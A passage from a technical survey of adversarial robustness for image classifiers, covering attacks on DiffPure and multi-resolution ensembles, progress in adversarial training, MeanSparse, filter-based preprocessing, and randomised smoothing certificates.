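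Tramèr and colleagues note that AutoAttack was tested on four of their thirteen defences and only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely. The published figures clearly support this for k-Winners-Take-All but not for ME-Net. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 15%, or 32% with adversarial training. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.2% and 26.3% respectively, though the versions tested may have differed slightly.

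AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors, because it doesn't try to avoid rejection. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made it the standard test for their leaderboard but excluded three other kinds of defence that they thought no fixed attack could measure reliably: classifiers whose gradients are mostly zero, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation loop for each image. These rules would exclude several of the 2018 defences, such as thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. For the models it accepts, the leaderboard also lists any lower accuracy that other researchers find with adaptive attacks.

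*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. At a budget of 8/255, even simple detectors catch nearly all the images it produces, so the paper argues that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors. Roth and colleagues' detector also caught nearly all ordinary PGD examples, but it caught none from an attack designed to evade it.

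AutoAttack moves second in one respect, because it computes its changes to an input from the defender's finished weights. But its method was public before the defender designed anything, so a designer can respond to it, even by accident, by keeping whichever ideas happen to make it fail. Tramèr and colleagues state this as an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still lists the reliability of fixed attack suites among the field's disputes.

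Tramèr and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them by hand for each defence. Their thirteen cases partly support this, since no single strategy would have broken every defence. But the informal theorem applies only to an attack fixed in advance, so it doesn't rule out a program that studies each new defence and writes an attack for it.

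## Diffusion purification and multi-resolution ensembles, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, defence designers had AutoAttack, the advice drawn from the thirteen failures of 2020, and methods for attacking random steps (EOT) and steps without a useful gradient (BPDA). In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used all of these attacks to test DiffPure, a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model before passing it to an ordinary classifier. They reported higher robust accuracy than the best adversarially trained networks of the same design. Later attacks removed about a third of that accuracy when the defence purifies each image once, and about 86% when the attacker needs only one success among many tries.

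### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model is an image generator. Its designers add random noise to training images in many small steps and train a network to undo each step. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and run the network repeatedly. DiffPure starts partway through this process, from a noisy version of the input:

1. Mix the input x with noise η from a bell curve, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · η, where α sets how much of the image to keep.
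2. Run the denoising steps to recover a clean-looking image, adding a little fresh noise at each step.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, so the noise at each pixel is typically about five times the largest change allowed by a budget of 8/255. That should drown out the attacker's pattern, but with too much noise the model may produce a different picture from the one it received. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as the noise increases. The theorem doesn't establish how alike they are at the noise level DiffPure uses, so researchers could only find out whether that level was enough by attacking the defense.

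The classifier needs no retraining, and the defence isn't specific to one kind of attack. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. On ImageNet at 4/255, three classifiers had robust accuracies between 41% and 44%. The attacks were so slow that the researchers used only 512 test images from each dataset.

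### Differentiating through the purifier

To attack the whole defence, the attacker needs a gradient that passes back through every denoising step. Each step runs a deep network, so the full computation has thousands of layers. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) describes three difficulties. As with some of the 2018 defences, the gradient can vanish or explode, and the randomness makes it noisy. Ordinary backpropagation also stores every intermediate value, so memory use grows with each denoising step.

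BPDA avoids computing the gradient through the purifier by treating purification as if it did nothing, but purification changes the image too much for that to work well. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA, far more than under attacks that use that gradient.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method for their main tests. It treats denoising as a continuous process described by a differential equation, and computes the gradient by solving a second equation from the output back to the input. This needs very little memory and is exact in theory, but a computer solves both equations in finite steps, and small errors can make the backward solution drift from the path the image actually took.

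When they replaced the denoising procedure with one that adds no fresh noise, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness made the defence stronger, but it could also have kept the attack from finding adversarial examples that existed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *ADBM* with a stronger attack, and found 45.83% accuracy with fresh noise and 41.21% without it. Most of the original 31-point gap therefore probably came from the weakness of the first attack.

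### Better gradients

Lee and Kim shortened the computation by having the diffusion model remove the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. With few enough steps, the computation fits in memory, so ordinary backpropagation works. The resulting gradient only approximates that of the full defence. Even so, PGD with averaging over random draws reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% using this gradient, compared with 74.38% using the adjoint method. The two tests differed mainly in the gradient, so the change of gradient accounts for most of the 27.5-point drop.

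With the shorter process, AutoAttack still left accuracy at 63.60%, so Lee and Kim recommend testing purifiers using PGD with averaging. They also found that purification could weaken a network that was already robust. One adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% to 58.24% when the purifier was added, although Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination helped.

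Kang and colleagues kept all the denoising steps. Their program saves only the images passed between steps, then recomputes each step's intermediate values when the gradient calculation reaches it. This takes more computation but keeps memory use almost constant. They also gave the attack a second goal of pushing the partly denoised images away from the noisy images at the same stage of the forward process. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 46.88%, almost exactly Lee and Kim's figure. On ImageNet, one classifier's accuracy fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

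Li and colleagues got a similar result without the second goal. They ran PGD for 200 steps with the full gradient, averaging over 20 random draws at each step, and DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 45.83%. It was 45.64% with twice as many draws and 46.16% with twice as many steps, both within the variation between runs. Nie and colleagues had already averaged over 20 draws, so extra averaging explains little of the drop from the accuracy they originally reported.

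Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that averaging over every draw could misdirect the attack, because some purifications are much harder to attack than others. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable ones. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, doubted that this selectivity was necessary. They had found errors in all the earlier programs that recompute gradients step by step. In some, rounding could make the denoiser run at slightly different diffusion times on the backward pass than on the forward pass. After they corrected these errors, the selective attack succeeded on only three more of 256 images than plain averaging did when DiffPure used a majority vote, and it did worse than plain averaging against another purifier.

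### One purification, ten purifications or a vote

Most earlier tests purified the finished adversarial example once and checked the label. Because purification is random, a single run gives a noisy measure of the defence, and it understates the risk when an attacker can resubmit the same image. Wang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues also tested a defence that purifies the image ten times and takes the most common label.

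Suppose an adversarial example fools the classifier on 10% of purifications. The attack will usually appear to fail in a single check. Over ten purifications, the chance that it fools the classifier at least once is 65%, but the chance that it does so more than half the time is about 1 in 7,000. The table shows how much the choice between these criteria matters for DiffPure. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the larger of the two classifiers that Nie and colleagues used.

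| Evaluation | How the attack gets its gradient | What counts as correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter process | One purification | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | Step by step, with a second goal | One purification | 45.31 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Step by step, corrected | Most common label of ten | 39.45 |
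| Kassis and colleagues | Step by step, corrected | All ten purifications | 17.19 |

The last two rows use the same kind of attack and gradient, so the 22-point difference comes from the rule for success. Correct gradients still matter under the strictest rule. The selective attack left 22.66% accuracy in Wang and colleagues' program and 10.16% after Kassis and colleagues rebuilt it with corrected gradients.

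Under the strictest rule, the attacker can get far more than ten tries, because the attack checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first success. Even BPDA reduces accuracy to 32.81% under this rule, compared with 72.27% under the vote. The rule is a reasonable model of a spammer who can resubmit a message indefinitely, but it is too pessimistic for a system that blocks people after a few attempts.

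The strongest of these attacks therefore reduce DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 38% if the defender uses a vote, and to 10% if the attacker needs only one success among many draws. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so the 38% figure has a standard error of about three points. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 30–33% under a vote of eight purifications and 12–21% when all eight had to be right.

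Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together, because DiffPure's noise easily removes changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel. The attack left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet, even when the defence used a vote. This undercuts the claim that purification protects against kinds of attack the defender hasn't prepared for. It doesn't show how much accuracy survives under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, because the attack limits perceived difference instead.

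### Later purifiers

Several later defences use guidance, which steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input but can also preserve the attacker's changes. Lee and Kim tested one such purifier, GDMP, and found that its accuracy under attack was 24.06% with its usual guidance and 38.44% without it. The two versions had scored almost the same under BPDA, so that test did not reveal the problem.

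MimicDiffusion builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. Kassis and colleagues concluded that the attack in the original test had no meaningful gradient to follow. With the missing gradient restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the purified copies of each image voted on its label, and to 2.73% when every copy had to be classified correctly.

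Other changes brought smaller gains. Lee and Kim purified each image eight times in a row, starting with small amounts of noise, and raised accuracy from 46.84% to 55.82%. Li and colleagues retrained the diffusion model to turn noisy adversarial examples back into clean images, and improved on DiffPure by 4.4 points on average. Both teams measured these gains in their own tests.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) accepts that earlier work overestimated the benefit of purification, but researchers are still looking for better purifiers, as in *NADD* (2026). DiffPure's original score is also still used for comparison. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built from simulated oscillators that start in random states. It reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against DiffPure's 71.29%, under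 a version of AutoAttack that averages over 20 draws. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure the same way, so the new defence's score may also be too high. Habibi and colleagues also ran PGD, transfer and black-box attacks, but their PGD attack averaged over only five draws.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a network robust by giving it many views of the same image. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, stacked together. Small classifiers attached to its inner layers each score every class, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores so that no single layer can determine the answer.

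Suppose three layers score "cat" and "dog" as follows, and an attacker has fooled only the third.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Cat, minus the layer's top score | Dog, minus the layer's top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

A plain average gives "dog" the win, by 7.7 to 3. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's top score, as in the last two columns. It then subtracts each class's top score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both are already 0. Finally, it takes a score near the middle of each column. Using the second highest, "cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets −2, so "cat" wins. (The released code takes the third highest, from more layers.)

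The −2 comes entirely from layer 2, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool layer 1. As the image changes, the score may come from a different layer, and the gradient can change abruptly, much as in k-Winners-Take-All.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed that, without adversarial training, their defence reached 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Following its gradient from a blank image towards "cat" also produced cat-like features, which was unusual and suggested that the gradients were meaningful. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, were not convinced, because ME-Net had shown similar behaviour before it failed in 2020.

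They trained the defence with its released code and ran Zimmermann and colleagues' test with planted adversarial examples. The original attack passed only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages, with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
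| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, then transfer | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from making adversarial examples with CrossMax removed, then using them against the full defence. This shows that CrossMax had been hiding useful gradients. Combining this attack with a second one lowered accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%. All the techniques were already known. The tests used only 100 images from each dataset, but the drops are far too large to be due to chance. The tests don't cover the adversarially trained version, for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan had claimed even higher robustness, because its weights and training code were not public.

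### A mistake in the attack

The near-zero accuracy first reported under the attack was wrong. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change to the image had reached about 30/255 by the fourth round and could reach 160/255 after 20.

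Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures above, along with a second group's results from an independent attack on the defence. They now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. The repaired attack still broke the defence, as was the case with the 2020 correction on activation pruning.

Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence that combines 54 layers. In a preliminary result, it kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under an attack with the correct budget. That is higher than Zhang and colleagues' 13.6% for the released version, but less than half of the 48% originally claimed.

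Fort then questioned whether every successful attack should count as an error. He showed a lecture audience two altered images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the network that a picture of a house was now a road, and that a picture of the sea was now a mountain. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the network's new label is arguably reasonable. But two images and a short list of answers are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that only some of the changes in their own adversarial examples resembled the new class. Neither they nor Fort measured how often such a resemblance occurs, so it is unclear how many of the defence's failures people would share.

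## Adversarial training, the defence that has kept part of its accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under the attacks of 2018 and 44% under AutoAttack, while the accuracy of most defences published around the same time fell close to zero. They had trained it on adversarial examples that they regenerated as its weights changed. A defender who trains this way still commits to a network before the attacker responds, but has already prepared that network for the response.

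### Training against the worst change

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's task as a saddle-point problem, in which one side minimises what the other maximises:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of permitted changes, and E for the average over images x and their labels y. This is the game in which the defender moves first, with loss in place of accuracy. The inner problem is to attack a given network, and the outer problem is to find the weights that do best under that attack. In practice, training alternates between the two:

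1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the current network. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
4. Repeat with a new batch and a new attack.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst score for a cat image is its clean score minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which for the cat in the first section was 0.9 − 0.96 = −0.06. Training can raise that worst score by shrinking weights that add little to the clean score, since the attacker can use each weight to lower the score.

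Step 3 treats the attack as fixed, although new weights would lead to a different attack. Hamm and Mehra designed their penalty to account for this. Danskin's theorem explains why leaving it out can be harmless. If step 2 finds the exact worst change and the loss is smooth, the gradient at the attacked image also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, because a slight shift in the attack barely changes the loss near a maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, because ReLU has a corner at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

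### Why the training gives no guarantee

If the true inner maximum for an image were small enough, no permitted change could fool the network on that image. Certifying this requires an upper bound on the maximum, but PGD gives only a lower bound, the highest loss it found. If PGD finds a loss of 0.2 while another point within the budget has a loss of 3, training treats 0.2 as the worst case.

A weak attack in step 2 causes a further problem, because the loss measured with it can fall either when the network becomes more robust or when it becomes harder for that particular attack to search. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD could also fail when the network was small. Some small networks gave every image the same label,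 although they could learn the ordinary task.

The best CIFAR-10 network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The attack was stronger when the attacker could see the exact weights. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself left 50.0% accuracy, while the same attack on an independently trained copy, transferred to the original, left 64.2%. Examples made on an undefended version left 86.0%, close to the accuracy on clean images. Using a robust copy instead of an undefended network therefore lowered accuracy by about 22 points, and using the exact weights lowered it by another 14.

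### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench records the method's progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table lists some of the main advances, with each network's robust accuracy under the strongest attack on record as of April 2026.

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' original method | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | A loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92 | 53.08 |
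| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | A larger network, with extra images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2017 and 2020 but by only 8 between 2020 and 2024. The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026.

Extra images help because these networks learn to resist attacks on their training images much better than on new ones. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that one leading network, under the same attack, classified 93.4% of the training images correctly but only 73.9% of the test images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now use diffusion models to generate millions more.

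### What more computing would buy

The top entry comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula to the loss under attack:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

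The fit implies that a defender with more computing power should enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, both should grow roughly tenfold. By this standard, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same computation, beat it by about a point. The paper's best network was trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

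Each step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, one to get the output and two to compute the gradient for the weights. An adversarial step takes about 27: 20 for ten steps of PGD, one for the clean output that the attack needs, and six for the update, which uses both clean and attacked images.

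The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, even with unlimited perfect training images. The exact ceiling is unreliable because the prediction extrapolates more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit the formula. The prediction of slow progress is better supported, because the formula accurately predicted the loss for datasets left out of the fit.

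### Images that people also misread

To find out why there is a ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. The network misread about 630 of these even without an attack. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the images.

The three people averaged about 64% accuracy on these images, 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If the other 7,371 images were all classified correctly, accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

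An image counted as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The network's accuracy is 73.71% on the full test set and 79.49% on the valid images alone.

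This partly answers the question Fort raised with his altered house and sea. Some changes within 8/255 do alter what people see, but they account for at most about a quarter of this network's failures. The count is rough, since the three judges all worked on the study and the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. People's 90% also doesn't measure how well they would do under attack, because the attack targeted the network, so its match with the formula's 90% may be a coincidence. Attacking a more robust network would produce different images, and people might misread more of them or fewer.

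### MeanSparse

Amini and colleagues tried to improve finished networks without retraining them. Their operator, MeanSparse, sits in front of each activation function. For every channel, which is one of the features a layer computes across the image, they record the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The operator then replaces any value close to the mean with the mean itself:

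output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and a otherwise.

If μ is 1, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.2, every value from 0.9 to 1.1 becomes 1, while 1.15 passes through unchanged. They reasoned that small variations around the mean carry little information about the image but that an attacker can exploit them. Adding the operator to Bartoldson and colleagues' network raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points.

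The operator is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero, as with thermometer encoding. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this and ran two checks on a much smaller network. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, accuracy was 60.3% with the operator and 57.4% without it. They also built an adaptive attack that penalised changes the operator would block, but it lowered accuracy only from 53.9% to 53.6%, still above the unmodified network's 51.6%. That attack avoids the flat region instead of restoring the gradient inside it.

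RobustBench lists results for AutoAttack's two versions of PGD combined with BPDA, which restores the gradient. The record fell from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the network Amini and colleagues had started from. A second MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below its starting network's 71.07%. The first shortfall, 61 images in 10,000, is too small to show that the operator does harm, but neither network kept its reported gain.

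The same thing happened to an earlier entry, which added a component based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.28%. Adversarial examples made on the network without the component reduced that to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%. In all three cases, the remaining accuracy was roughly what adversarial training had already provided.

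### A preprocessor from 2026

Two defences published in 2026 have reported scores close to or above the record. One is the oscillator network described in the last section, at 76.63%. Habibi and colleagues caution that this score isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard, because they used a version of AutoAttack for random defences.

The other combines adversarial training with a simple filter. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image and then smooth it many times with a bilateral filter. This filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of similar colour so that edges stay sharp. The noise typically moves a value by about 46/255, nearly six times the attacker's budget. They argue that noise defeats attacks that succeed only in a thin region, because a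 random change will probably move the image out of it. The filter shrinks any change to the image, so it defeats attacks that need nearly the whole budget but can miss those that need only a small change.

Their largest network, which filters each image 100 times, has 90.12% clean accuracy, 74.32% under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. The last figure is the relevant one because the defence is random, and it is slightly below Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. But the network is about half as large and took roughly a third as much computation to train, so the result would be useful if it held.

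The evidence for that is thin. In one test on a network without adversarial training, a ten-step attack left 36.5% accuracy, but a 50-step attack that averaged over only two draws left 18.9%. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws against activation pruning, and later teams used 20 against DiffPure. For their own filter, Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack that leaves out the noise and works on the filtered image. They describe that image as the preprocessor's true average output, which is only approximately right because the filter is nonlinear and comes after the noise. They ran the attack for at most ten steps and reported results only for the smaller networks.

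Their defence still helped under this attack, but it lost most of its advantage at larger budgets. They suspect that the filter hides some gradients. Part of the reported gain also comes from a weak baseline. They report 70.9% for one mid-sized network with the filter and 64.4% without it, but RobustBench lists 67.31% for the same design trained by other researchers with the same amount of synthetic data.

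### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides how much clean accuracy the defender gave up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 networks on RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against the same or a similar design |
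|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The ten most robust networks in the first row lose less, an average of 5.85 points against the best ordinary network. The last column is uncertain because, for about half the networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact design and used that of a similar one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. The column may also understate the loss, because many of the robust networks trained on millions of extra images, and an ordinary network given the same images might have done better.

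Whether adversarial training is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often inputs are attacked. Suppose an undefended network scores 99.5% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. Bartoldson and colleagues' robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial. Against RobustBench's own undefended network, which has 94.78% clean accuracy, the threshold is about 1.5%. Both calculations count every mistake equally, but a mistake that an attacker has chosen may do far more harm than an ordinary one.

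A defender can also choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy by mixing a robust network with an ordinary one. One RobustBench entry that does this has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

### Changing the kind of attack

The saddle-point objective covers only the changes in the set S, which the defender has to choose before training. An attacker who isn't bound by a benchmark's rules can find out what S contains and make a different kind of change. Before adding their operator, Amini and colleagues measured this on a small network trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

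| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.59 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 68.88 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 (the training budget) | 49.12 |
| ℓ∞, 12/255 | 28.12 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 11.97 |
| ℓ2, 128/255 (about 0.5) | 59.98 |

Doubling the ℓ∞ budget removes most of the remaining accuracy. Accuracy does not drop sharply at 8/255, though Mądry and colleagues did see a sharp drop on MNIST just beyond the training budget.

The ℓ2 result is more telling because the attacker's limit of 0.5 is less than a third of the ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255 allows, which is up to 1.74. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 would move each value by only about 2.3/255, and the network keeps roughly 76% accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack of that size. The ℓ2 attacker lowers accuracy to 60% by concentrating the change on the most important pixels and moving them further than the training budget allowed. The 20 networks on RobustBench's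 list for this ℓ2 budget average 76.4%, although many of them are larger.

Stalder and colleagues found a wider gap with another small network that they trained with a faster form of adversarial training. The network kept 40.3% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit close to 8/255, and 20.9% under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which penalizes large changes but sets no limit on them.

The defender can respond by training against several norms at once, but this seems to lower clean accuracy further. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. One was trained only against ℓ1 changes, where the limit applies to the sum of the changes to all the values, and the other against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together. The first labels 87.06% of clean images correctly and the second 81.74%, though different teams trained them and other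 differences may contribute to the gap. Even the second network was not trained against small rotations, which shift every edge in the picture and can exceed all three limits while leaving the object easy to recognise.

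## Randomised smoothing, a defence with a proof

When PGD fails to fool a network on some image, an adversarial example may still exist. A certificate rules this out by proving that no change within a stated budget alters the label. Even if the defender commits first and publishes everything about the network, an attacker who stays within the budget cannot succeed.

Randomised smoothing gives such certificates for classifiers of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives exactly how much robustness it can guarantee.

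### A vote over noisy copies

To classify an image, the defender makes many copies of it, adds fresh random noise to each, runs an ordinary network on every copy and returns the most common label. The ordinary network is called the base classifier, f, and the whole procedure is the smoothed classifier, g:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + η) = c ),

where η is noise drawn from a bell curve, separately for each pixel value. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

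R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

- R is the certified radius.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- p_A is the probability that f gives a noisy copy of x the most common label.
- p_B is the same probability for the runner-up.
- Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. The smoothed classifier will still answer "cat" after any change to the image shorter than R. Such a change could alter one value by 163 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 3 steps each.

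The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, its typical ℓ2 length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius. Networks trained only on clean images do badly on such noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images too.

### Why the radius holds

With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The defender knows that the classifier labelled 10% of the original cloud "dog", but not where in the cloud those copies lie. The proof therefore assumes the worst arrangement.

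Moving the cloud by δ makes some noisy images more likely than before, and the increase is greatest for those furthest in the direction of δ. The dog labels do the most harm if they all lie there, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ then matters, and it follows a single bell curve. After the change, the share of copies labelled "cat" is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

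where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. In the example, "cat" keeps at least 75% of the vote after a change of length 0.3, and just over 50% after one of 0.64. A change of 0.8 could cut its share to 38%.

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier and doesn't rely on failed attacks as evidence. Hidden gradients, which misled the designers of many earlier defences, therefore cannot make this defence look more robust than it is.

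The certificate can understate a classifier's robustness, because real networks rarely have the worst arrangement. Cohen and colleagues construct a smoothed classifier that gives every input the same label, but whose certified radius can be as close to zero as they like. Certified accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under PGD is an upper bound.

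### From exact probabilities to samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence, and use it in the formula in place of p_A. If this value is not above one half, give no certificate.

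The guarantee now has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each image, because the defender's random samples may be unrepresentative. More samples bring the estimate closer to the true value. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 copies "cat", the safe value for p_A is about 0.87 and the radius in the example shrinks from 0.64 to 0.56. If it labels 90,000 of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is 0.63.

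Sampling also limits the radius anyone can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the safe value for that label's probability is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. PixelDP, an earlier version of smoothing with a looser proof, had certified 16%. No other kind of certificate had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

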